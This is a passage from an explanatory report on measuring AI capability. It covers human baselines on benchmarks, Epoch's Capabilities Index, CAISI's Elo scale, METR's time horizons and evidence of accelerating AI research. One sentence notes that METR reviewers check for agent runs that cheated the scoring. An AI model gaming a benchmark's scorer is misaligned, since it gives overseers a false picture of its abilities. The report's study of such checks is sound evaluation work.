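Comparisons with human performance also depend on the time allowed. RE-Bench gives AI agents and human experts the same complex tasks with a fixed time budget. According to the 2025 Index, the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI when both had 32 hours. On the Index's scale, AI would be at 400% or 50% of human performance, depending on the time budget. The experts who scored 53.7% on LongBench v2 had only 15 minutes per question. People working with long documents would normally take longer, and would probably do better.

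Tools and pay also affect human baselines. People with a search engine and no deadline will beat people working from memory, and badly paid participants may hurry and score below their ability. Online workers scored 34.5% on MMLU, which could reflect either haste or low ability.

In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed how AI researchers collect human baselines and drew up a checklist for collecting them properly. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises the faults they found: samples are often small or consist of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models don't always answer the same items, and researchers don't report uncertainty. Romero and colleagues add that the easy recruits are typically graduate students, collaborators or online workers, who don't represent humanity as a whole.

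Several of the benchmarks described so far have these faults. The human score on RefactorBench comes from one developer. The 2025 Index compares a model's 35.5% on BigCodeBench with a "human standard of 97%", although the 97% comes from programmers who worked on only a sample of the tasks. The expert score on MMLU is usually reported to one decimal place, as 89.8%, although it is partly based on guesses.

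A human score on one test also doesn't carry over to the harder test that replaces it. The human score of 89.8% on MMLU doesn't show how experts would do on the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro. Romero and colleagues point out that this limits the use of human scores, since saturation forces researchers to replace tests so often.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, sets out what readers need to judge a human baseline. Developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the test conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgment. The SWE-bench Verified line on the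 Index's chart doesn't meet the first of these requirements.

### A baseline that comes with its methods

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, set a careful human baseline for SWE-bench. It studied whether patches that pass the benchmark's automatic tests would satisfy the people who run the software projects. For comparison, it also measured how often those people accept patches written by humans. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes the procedure in enough detail for readers to check it.

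METR recruited four active maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 of the original human fixes, without being told which were which. The reviews took place on GitHub, as real ones do. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers rated their work highly. The maintainers could accept a patch or ask for changes, and they estimated how much progress each one made towards an acceptable patch.

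The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes. All of these fixes had passed the automatic tests and been added to the real software years earlier, so the same human work scores 100% on the tests and 68% in the maintainers' review. The maintainers rated the average human fix as 90% of the way to an acceptable patch, and much of the disagreement was about details such as style.

METR then divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, which is the Index's formula with a measured baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower on average than under the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed those tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

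With 47 patches, chance alone could move the 68% baseline by about 13 points either way, so the model at 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR says it left this uncertainty out of its confidence intervals. The maintainers might also have recognised some of the old fixes, which would make the baseline too high, or judged them by stricter modern standards, which would make it too low. The study doesn't measure how well people solve the tasks. METR warns against reading the numbers as a like-for-like comparison between people and AI, because the human programmers had feedback from colleagues while they worked and the AI agents had a single attempt.

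This baseline is good because readers can see how it was produced. People and models went through the same review, the reviewers were qualified and didn't know who had written what, and METR reports the sample size and the method's weaknesses.

### What the charts show reliably

Both charts show when a model passed people more reliably than they show how far ahead it is. A model crosses the human line when its score equals the human score. That point depends on the human score, but not on the first score, the choice between subtracting and dividing, or any conversion to logits.

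When models improve quickly, even a doubtful human score can give a fairly precise date for when they passed human performance. On GPQA, o1 scored about 78% in September 2024, and OpenAI's o3 reached 87.7% by the end of that year. Models had passed the 65% and 69.7% human baselines by September at the latest, and they passed the 81.2% baseline about three months later. But today's best model scores anywhere from +32 to +114 on Kiela's scale, depending on which of the three baselines is used.

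The comparison fails when a benchmark's human baselines are far apart. GPT-3 outscored the online workers tested on MMLU as soon as the test came out in 2020, but no model passed the estimated expert score until December 2023, when Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra. The comparison also fails when the human baseline is unknown. This is the case for SWE-bench Verified, so the Index's chart can't show when a model passed human performance on it.

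The order in which models reached the human baseline on different benchmarks is fairly reliable if the crossings are years apart. The 2026 Index reports that models had long since matched people on SuperGLUE and on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. They had only recently reached or approached the human level on GPQA and MMMU, and were still below it on OSWorld. Reasonable changes to the baselines could easily reverse the order of GPQA and MMMU, but none would put OSWorld before ImageNet.

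The charts also show saturation well, which is what Kiela and colleagues built theirs to do. When a line climbs past the human level and then goes flat, models are usually close to the benchmark's maximum score. On the Index's chart, the MMLU line can't rise above 111%, so a flat stretch just below that is a sign that researchers need a harder test. A line that simply ends doesn't show saturation, though. In Our World in Data's version, every line ends in 2023, including those for benchmarks on which models have kept improving since.

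## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one number fitted to many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most developed attempt so far to put AI benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI works out how hard each benchmark is from the scores of the AI models that took it, and gives each model a single number for its capability. The index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses no human scores, unlike the charts that compare AI with people.

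Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with funding from Google DeepMind, where two of them work. They wanted to track progress beyond the point where any one benchmark saturates.

### One curve for each benchmark

The index assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))),

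where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a the benchmark's slope. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A more capable model should score higher than that and a weaker one lower. The logit of the expected score is a(C − D), so this is Rasch's model with a whole benchmark in place of a single question, plus a slope that can differ between benchmarks.

Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

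| Index value | Model with that value | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| 162.5 | Claude Fable 5 | 80% | 97% |

The middle two rows are Epoch's own figures, and the other two follow from the formula. They are the scores the curves predict, which can differ from the models' actual scores.

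For a model's score to rise from 20% to 80%, its logit has to go from −1.39 to 1.39, a gain of 2.77. Dividing that gain by a benchmark's slope gives the number of index points this takes, which is about 35 on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability well, but only if they are near its difficulty. Two models with index scores of 120 and 130 should score about 3 percentage points apart on ARC-AGI and 11 apart on WeirdML.

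According to Ho and colleagues, a benchmark's slope depends on how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all within a short stretch of the scale. If the tasks range from easy to hard, that change takes a longer stretch and the curve is shallower.

### Turning an exam score into a coding score

The scores alone don't show whether a test is hard or the models that took it are weak. Epoch separates test difficulty from model ability by using models that took more than one test. Suppose there are three tests, each with a slope of 0.1, and two models that have each taken two of them.

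| | Exam | Puzzles | Coding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 88% | 50% | |
| Model Y | | 73% | 27% |

X's score of 88% on the exam has a logit of 2, so X is 20 points above the exam's difficulty. X scored 50% on the puzzles, so its ability equals their difficulty, and the puzzles are 20 points harder than the exam. Y is 10 points above the puzzles and 10 below the coding test, so the coding test is 20 points harder than the puzzles and 40 harder than the exam. We can now estimate that X would score about 12% on the coding test and Y about 95% on the exam. This is the anchor design that educational testers use, with the puzzles as the anchor.

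On this scale, 95% on the exam and 27% on the coding test are equivalent because we would expect both from a model as capable as Y. This doesn't mean that the scores took equal effort to reach or that the model has mastered the same share of each subject. The equivalence doesn't apply to people, since a programmer who never studied chemistry might get 20% on the exam and 90% on the coding test. It might not apply to next year's models either. If laboratories put more effort into programming, a model that scores 95% on the exam might score 60% on the coding test, and a new fit would lower the coding test's estimated difficulty even though its tasks hadn't changed.

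For any two benchmarks, the formula gives a general conversion:

logit(score on 2) = (a₂ / a₁) × logit(score on 1) + a₂(D₁ − D₂).

WeirdML and ARC-AGI have equal difficulty, so the last term is zero. The ratio of the slopes is about 2.6, so a model that scores 60% on WeirdML should score about 74% on ARC-AGI, and one that scores 30% on WeirdML should score about 10%.

In the real data, the chain of shared models spans several years. Early models took tests such as WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to and would be too easy for current models to be informative. Current models take tests such as FrontierMath, on which early models would score zero. Models released in between link the two groups. Epoch added older benchmarks, with scores from developers' own reports, to cover a wider range of difficulty.

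### Why Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150

The benchmark scores don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. The predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, because each C − D is unchanged, or if we double all the capabilities and difficulties and halve the slopes. Epoch therefore had to choose two fixed points, as the makers of the Celsius scale did with freezing and boiling water. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to put the values in a convenient range. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 150 doesn't mean that a model is 15% more capable than one at 130.

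Ho and colleagues had instead fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 points on the index. GPT-4's score of 1.60 in the paper converts to 125, close to Epoch's current figure of 126.2.

Under the model, a 10-point gain multiplies the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, whatever the starting score. The factor is 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Epoch concludes that a step from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, which would make the index an interval scale. This matters most when people use the index to argue that progress has sped up.

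### What the Rosetta Stone paper found

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, or seven scores per model on average. Epoch ran five of the benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, with a consistent setup. The other scores came from developers, leaderboards and papers. Ho and colleagues left out any model with three scores or fewer.

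They then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty on extreme values. The fit took a few seconds. The order of the models looked sensible, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and both far ahead of GPT-4.

A better test is whether the fit can predict scores that were left out of it. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers fit the model to nine-tenths of the data, predict the remaining tenth, and repeat until they have predicted every score. Ho and colleagues report an R² of 0.86, meaning the predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Their mean squared error corresponds to a typical miss of about ten percentage points.

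Part of the 86% comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Some are easy for nearly every model and others are hard for nearly every model, so the average score on each benchmark would be enough to predict some of the variation. Looking at one benchmark at a time removes this effect. The average R² was then 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40, so one number per model still predicts a lot. The capability estimates also closely followed METR's estimates of how long a task each model can complete.

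The fit's errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than the fit predicted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code, and Google DeepMind for images. A separate analysis of almost the same data found a second dimension with a similar split.

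Ho and colleagues also checked how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks. When they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the best models still gained about 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with all the benchmarks. They also found that models came out 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks for which at least one large laboratory had published a score than on those for which none had. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, but if it is real, it equals about 3 points on the index, which is more than the gap between many rival models.

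It is harder to accept that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger (about 1 unit) than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (0.6 units), because many people found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that notable releases such as GPT-4o and o3 had made GPT-5 less of a surprise. They add that their estimates for early models are unreliable because those models have so few scores.

Difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are also unreliable. Suppose a model with an index value of 150 scores 2% on a new test and no other model does better. The test's difficulty is about 169 if its slope is 0.21, but about 199 if its slope is 0.08. While every score is near zero, both slopes fit the data almost equally well. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how hard the newest benchmarks are.

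### Ranges instead of single values

The paper gave each model one best value, with error bars showing how far that value could move before the total error rose by 5%. The current index uses a Bayesian fit, which starts from a wide range of possible capabilities and difficulties and narrows them to the combinations that are plausible given the scores. Epoch reports the average for each model and a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability, if the statistical model's assumptions hold.

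The new fit also treats noise more carefully. Each benchmark has its own noise level, so an erratic test counts for less. The noise shrinks near the ends of the scale according to

standard deviation = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)),

where μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's standard deviation at 50%. If σ is 10 percentage points, scores vary by 10 points around an expected 50%, by 6 around 90% and by 2 around 99%. A model now qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where they carry the most information.

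The table shows some of the values that Epoch AI gave in August 2026.

| Model | Released | Index value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
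| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.6 | 152.5 to 157.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |

The first four models are within a point and a half of each other, and each has a range of about six points, so their order means little. A gap of that size corresponds to about 2 percentage points on WeirdML.

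The two anchor models have no uncertainty range because Epoch sets their scores by definition. The other models' ranges describe their positions relative to these two, and they tend to widen with distance from them. GPT-5.1, at 149.6, has a range just over two points wide, while LLaMA-7B's is about 18 points wide. Part of the uncertainty about the leading models comes from the size of a point on the scale, and an error there would move all their scores up or down together. Two leading models may therefore be easier to compare than their separate ranges suggest.

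### Few scores, and not a random selection

Four usable scores are few for judging general capability. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has a value of 143.8, but its range runs from 140.5 to 157.8, so it could be well behind GPT-5 or well ahead of it.

The missing scores are also not missing at random, since developers prefer to publish good results. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) covers 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, but the 5,371 developer-reported scores it collected fill only 10.3% of the possible combinations. Epoch reduces the bias by running some tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish bad results as well as good ones. It also mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between open and closed models.

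Specialised models can get low values even if they are good at their speciality. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model, has a value of 95.6. LLaMA-13B, a smaller general model from the same year, has a higher value of 99.9, though their ranges overlap. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale. A mathematics value of 160 means a model does as well on mathematics tests as we would expect of a model with a general value of 160.

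### One score per benchmark

Ho and colleagues fitted the index to whole-benchmark scores because developers often don't publish a model's answers to individual questions. This lets them include many more benchmarks, but it makes the result depend on how test makers divide their questions into benchmarks. If someone published the two halves of a benchmark separately, the same questions would have twice the influence on the fit.

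Lin and Lin measured this effect by adding copies of existing benchmarks as if they were new ones. With every benchmark weighted equally, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in a ranking of 354. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63 places. An average shift of two places hardly matters across the whole ranking, but it could change which model ranks first.

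Item-level data also show which questions a model got right. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) fitted a curve with a difficulty, a slope and a guessing floor to every question in five benchmarks, using answers from more than 3,000 models. Models with identical percentages got different ability estimates because some questions separate strong models from weak ones much better than others. Between 23% and 31% of the models ranked more than ten places higher or lower than they did by percentage. The index misses these differences because it treats two models that score 60% on the same benchmark as having done equally well.

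### Mixed harnesses

Most of the scores in the Rosetta Stone paper came from outside Epoch, where different models may have run in different harnesses on the same test. On the old SWE-bench Pro, the choice of harness changed GPT-5.2 Codex's score by 0.62 logits. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that difference would change a model's index by 6 points if it were the model's only score. Seven or eight other scores would reduce the effect but not eliminate it. When a model had several results on one benchmark, Ho and colleagues took the highest, which favours models that people have tested more often.

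### The same curve for every benchmark

The formula gives every benchmark a smooth curve from 0 to 100%, although Ho and colleagues acknowledge that guessing sets a floor on some tests and errors set a ceiling. Epoch now normalises scores before using them, which can correct for the floor. The ceiling is harder to correct for because it differs between benchmarks and few people have measured it. If wrong answers in the key prevent the best models from scoring above 85%, the curve attributes the missing 15 points to the models' limitations and underestimates their ability.

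A curve can also have the wrong shape in the middle. Suppose half of a mathematics test is school arithmetic and the other half is research problems. As models improve, their scores rise to 50%, stay there for a long time, and then rise again. The formula allows only one smooth rise, so it would overrate some models and underrate others.

Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% instead of the S-curve. It did as well in cross-validation, with an R² of 0.87. On the straight line, going from 90 to 95% takes the same gain in capability as going from 50 to 55%, while on the S-curve it takes 3.7 times as much. Because both curves fit equally well, the claim that all index points are equal depends partly on which one is chosen. The curves differ mostly near 0 and 100%, so a model with several scores in the middle will get a similar value either way.

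### Linking MMLU to MMLU-Pro

The choice of scale can greatly affect how scores on one benchmark are linked to scores on another. Following progress from MMLU to its revision, MMLU-Pro, requires such a link. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) fitted a straight line from the old score to the new one, using six models with scores on both tests. The slope was 0.98 on logits and 1.31 on raw percentages.

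A slope of 1 means the new test is harder by a constant amount, and a slope above 1 means it also widens the gaps between models. Here the same six models support either conclusion, depending on whether scores are in percentages or logits. Suppose MMLU-Pro is one logit harder for every model. A model with 80% on MMLU would then get about 60% on MMLU-Pro, and one with 90% would get about 77%. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 17, but it stays the same in logits.

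When two benchmarks' scores are linked on the logit scale, the index's formula makes the slope of the link equal to the ratio of the benchmarks' own slopes. Costa's result therefore suggests that MMLU and MMLU-Pro have almost the same slope and differ mainly in difficulty, but six models are too few to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for the logit slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16, and Costa calculates that the comparison could reliably detect only departures from 1 of about 25%. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 23 models, if their scores had the same spread, and the same scatter around the fitted line, as those of these six.

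The uncertainty matters little over a short range. If a model scores 80% on MMLU and 60% on MMLU-Pro, and its MMLU score then rises to 90%, the two ends of the interval predict an MMLU-Pro score of 74% or 79%. The errors could add up over several such links in a row. Costa also stresses that MMLU-Pro makes different demands on reasoning, so even a perfect straight-line fit wouldn't prove that both tests measure the same ability.

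### A plain average instead

Artificial Analysis publishes a simpler, widely followed Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests in which knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. It runs the tests under the same conditions for every model, so there are no large gaps in the scores to fill in statistically. Readers can also see exactly how much each test counts.

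The average treats a percentage point as worth the same on every test before weighting, which is the assumption that the index from Epoch tries to avoid. One of the nine tests doesn't even produce a percentage. AA-Briefcase, a set of office tasks, gives an Elo rating, and Artificial Analysis converts it with

share = (Elo − 500) / 2000,

cut off at 0 and 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 25% and a rating of 1,500 becomes 50%. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so 200 Elo points add 1.5 points to the overall index. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1,000 instead, the same 200 points would add 3.

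Values of a plain average also stop being comparable when the tests change. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents. GPT-6 Astra led GDP.pdf with 33.2%. If a model scored 94% on a test with a 5% weight and scores 33% on its replacement, its average falls by 3 points. Perhaps for this reason, Artificial Analysis now has a separate Progress Index, which it fits with item response theory so that people can compare models released years apart.

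Fitted curves don't always predict better than averages. Lin and Lin hid some benchmarks, ranked the models from the rest, and checked how well those rankings matched the models' order on the hidden ones. They compared fitted curves with an average of scores rescaled to the same mean and spread. For models with at least three scores on a hand-picked set of ten benchmarks, the average did slightly better when only that set was used (a rank correlation of 0.82 against 0.80), and the curves did slightly better when all the benchmarks were used (0.84 against 0.83). For a wider group of models with sparser data, the curves led by 0.80 to 0.77. Fitted curves therefore seem to help mainly when models have taken different tests, which is the case Epoch designed its index for.

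### CAISI's scale

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government centre, has more complete data because it runs the tests itself. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, with fixed harnesses and limits on tokens. It fits Rasch's model to individual tasks, so each task has its own difficulty but no slope. It weights five domains equally, including mathematics and cybersecurity, so splitting a benchmark in two wouldn't give its domain more influence.

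CAISI reports the results as Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. The gap looks much smaller in benchmark percentages. On PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%, which gives GPT-5.5 less than five times the odds.

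Mixing easy and hard tasks can cause this. Suppose a weak model has odds of 10 to 1 on half the tasks and 1 to 10 on the other half, so it scores 50% overall. A model with 14 times those odds on every task would pass 99% of the easy half and 58% of the hard half, and score 79%. Its overall odds are a little under four times the weak model's. Because Epoch fits the overall scores, the benchmark's slope has to absorb this effect.

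Even with CAISI's controls, scores still depend partly on the test conditions. CAISI used a prompt from the developer for the mathematics benchmarks in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how a model compares with others. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On the set of benchmarks CAISI had committed to in advance, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro's value on Epoch's index, 149.2, is also close to GPT-5's 150.

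Four models have values on both scales, which lets us compare the gaps as well as the order.

| Model | Epoch's index | CAISI's Elo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 1,260 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 999 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | 800 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 149.3 | 749 |

Both scales rank GPT-5.5 first and Claude Opus 4.6 second, and neither clearly separates the other two models. Some agreement is expected because the scales share benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. The gaps between models match less well. Claude Opus 4.6 is 61% of the way from DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index and 43% of the way on CAISI's scale. If both were interval scales for the same ability, these shares would be equal. The uncertainty in Epoch's values is large enough to explain the difference, so we can't tell from four models whether the gaps really differ between the scales.

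## Time horizons, and whether progress has sped up

Points on Epoch's or CAISI's scale mean little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. METR, which had maintainers review AI-written patches, measures models in a familiar unit, the time people take to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed this measure and called it the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The chart of these horizons is among the best known in AI, and people often cite it, along with Epoch's index, as evidence that progress has sped up.

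### From task lengths to a horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI agents, times the people, and records how often each agent succeeds. It then fits a curve for each agent:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log h − log t))),

where t is the time people need for a task, h is the agent's horizon, and a says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the curve behind Epoch's index with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. But Epoch has to estimate difficulty from the models' scores, while METR gets it from the time people take.

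With a slope of 1 and natural logarithms, the odds of success are the agent's horizon h divided by the task length t. An agent with a two-hour horizon then has odds of 4 to 1 on a half-hour task, or 80%, and odds of 1 to 4 on an eight-hour task, or 20%. Its 80% horizon, which METR also reports, is 30 minutes. With a slope of 0.5, the same agent's 80% horizon is only 7.5 minutes, so two agents with equal 50% horizons can differ a lot in how reliable they are.

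The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work on its own. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on every two-hour task. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

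### Whose hours?

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original set had tasks that take people anywhere from one second to 16 hours. It combined a group of short software actions with two sets of longer tasks, one of them RE-Bench. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR runs an agent six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs that cheated the scoring.

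The people METR timed are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. These people start each task with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than hired people on tasks taken from METR's own code, according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. If people that fast had set the times, a two-hour horizon would be 12 minutes.

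In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed too few people, that they were too much like its own staff, and that the tasks are unrealistic. METR itself points out that almost none of the tasks involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

An error in the human times doesn't necessarily distort the trend. If everyone METR hired took twice as long as a typical expert, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but they would still double at the same rate. The error would distort the trend only if it changed with the length of the task, which is hard to rule out. METR (2026) timed people on just five of the 31 tasks in the current set that take eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates.

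### Twelve hours, sixteen hours and the ceiling

GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's o3 had one of about two hours in 2025. METR now puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, at 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

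METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. It reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for the model and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A fitted curve can locate the 50% point only if an agent fails enough tasks of about that length. When an agent passes most of the long tasks too, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on extrapolating the curve. The horizon can therefore saturate as exam scores do, even though hours have no upper limit. In September 2026, METR's page still had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

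Measuring tasks in human hours also doesn't put different domains on one scale. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied a version of its method to other kinds of task and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software. METR (2026) notes that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that require reading the screen, partly because models have poor vision. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would manage only one to three minutes of screen work. SWE-Lancer consists of paid freelance programming jobs, whose prices ought to reflect the hours involved, but price didn't predict whether a model would succeed. A curve based on human time may not fit such tasks at all.

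### Two reports of a speed-up

In the original trend, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. A constant doubling time makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a speed-up would make the line steeper.

Epoch AI found a speed-up in both measures. The best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and the time horizon began rising 40% faster in October 2024. If the index had been gaining 8 points a year, a 90% faster rise would be about 15 points a year. If horizons had been doubling every seven months, a 40% faster rise would mean doubling every five months. Epoch notes that the change came at about the same time as reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

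The size of the change is less certain than its direction. GPT-4 is one of the main reference points for the slow period, and Epoch's 90% range for its score was 114.6 to 132.7 in the data published with the finding. That range is wider than the gap between the scores of GPT-4 and o3-mini, which came out almost two years later.

Epoch AI returned to the question in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted models released after the data it was fitted to. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the index, the logarithm of the time horizon, and a scale built from mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines described the data best, with the line for reasoning models rising two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well, so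 Epoch couldn't settle on a growth rate.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives a model five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained for those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be easy to miss. It warns that the three measures with a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers.

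METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports a further speed-up at one company. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 members of staff.

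Part of the evidence that progress has sped up comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup, and thinks Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably caused most of it.

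"Well-specified" is an important restriction. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025, the basis for the comparison, may have been unusually slow. It says the figure could also be too low, if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

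Epoch's public values suggest another reason for caution, which is that part of Anthropic's speed-up may come from catching up after being behind in 2025 and then taking the lead. Anthropic's best public model went from 130 in June 2024 to 146.4 in September 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, so its pace rose from about 13 points a year to about 23. The best model from any company went from 132.3 in May 2024 to 150 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, which is about 15 points a year in both periods. This is only a rough check, because the values come from two editions of the index and each value has a range of several points.

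It also leaves out the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. But thezvi argues that the unreleased models rule this out, which readers can't check for themselves.

### The objection that the intervals are assumed

All these findings compare the sizes of gains, which is valid only on an interval scale, where every point represents the same amount of improvement. If a point on the index represents less improvement at 150 than at 130, scores can rise faster without models improving faster. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no one has justified treating any measure of AI capability as an interval scale.

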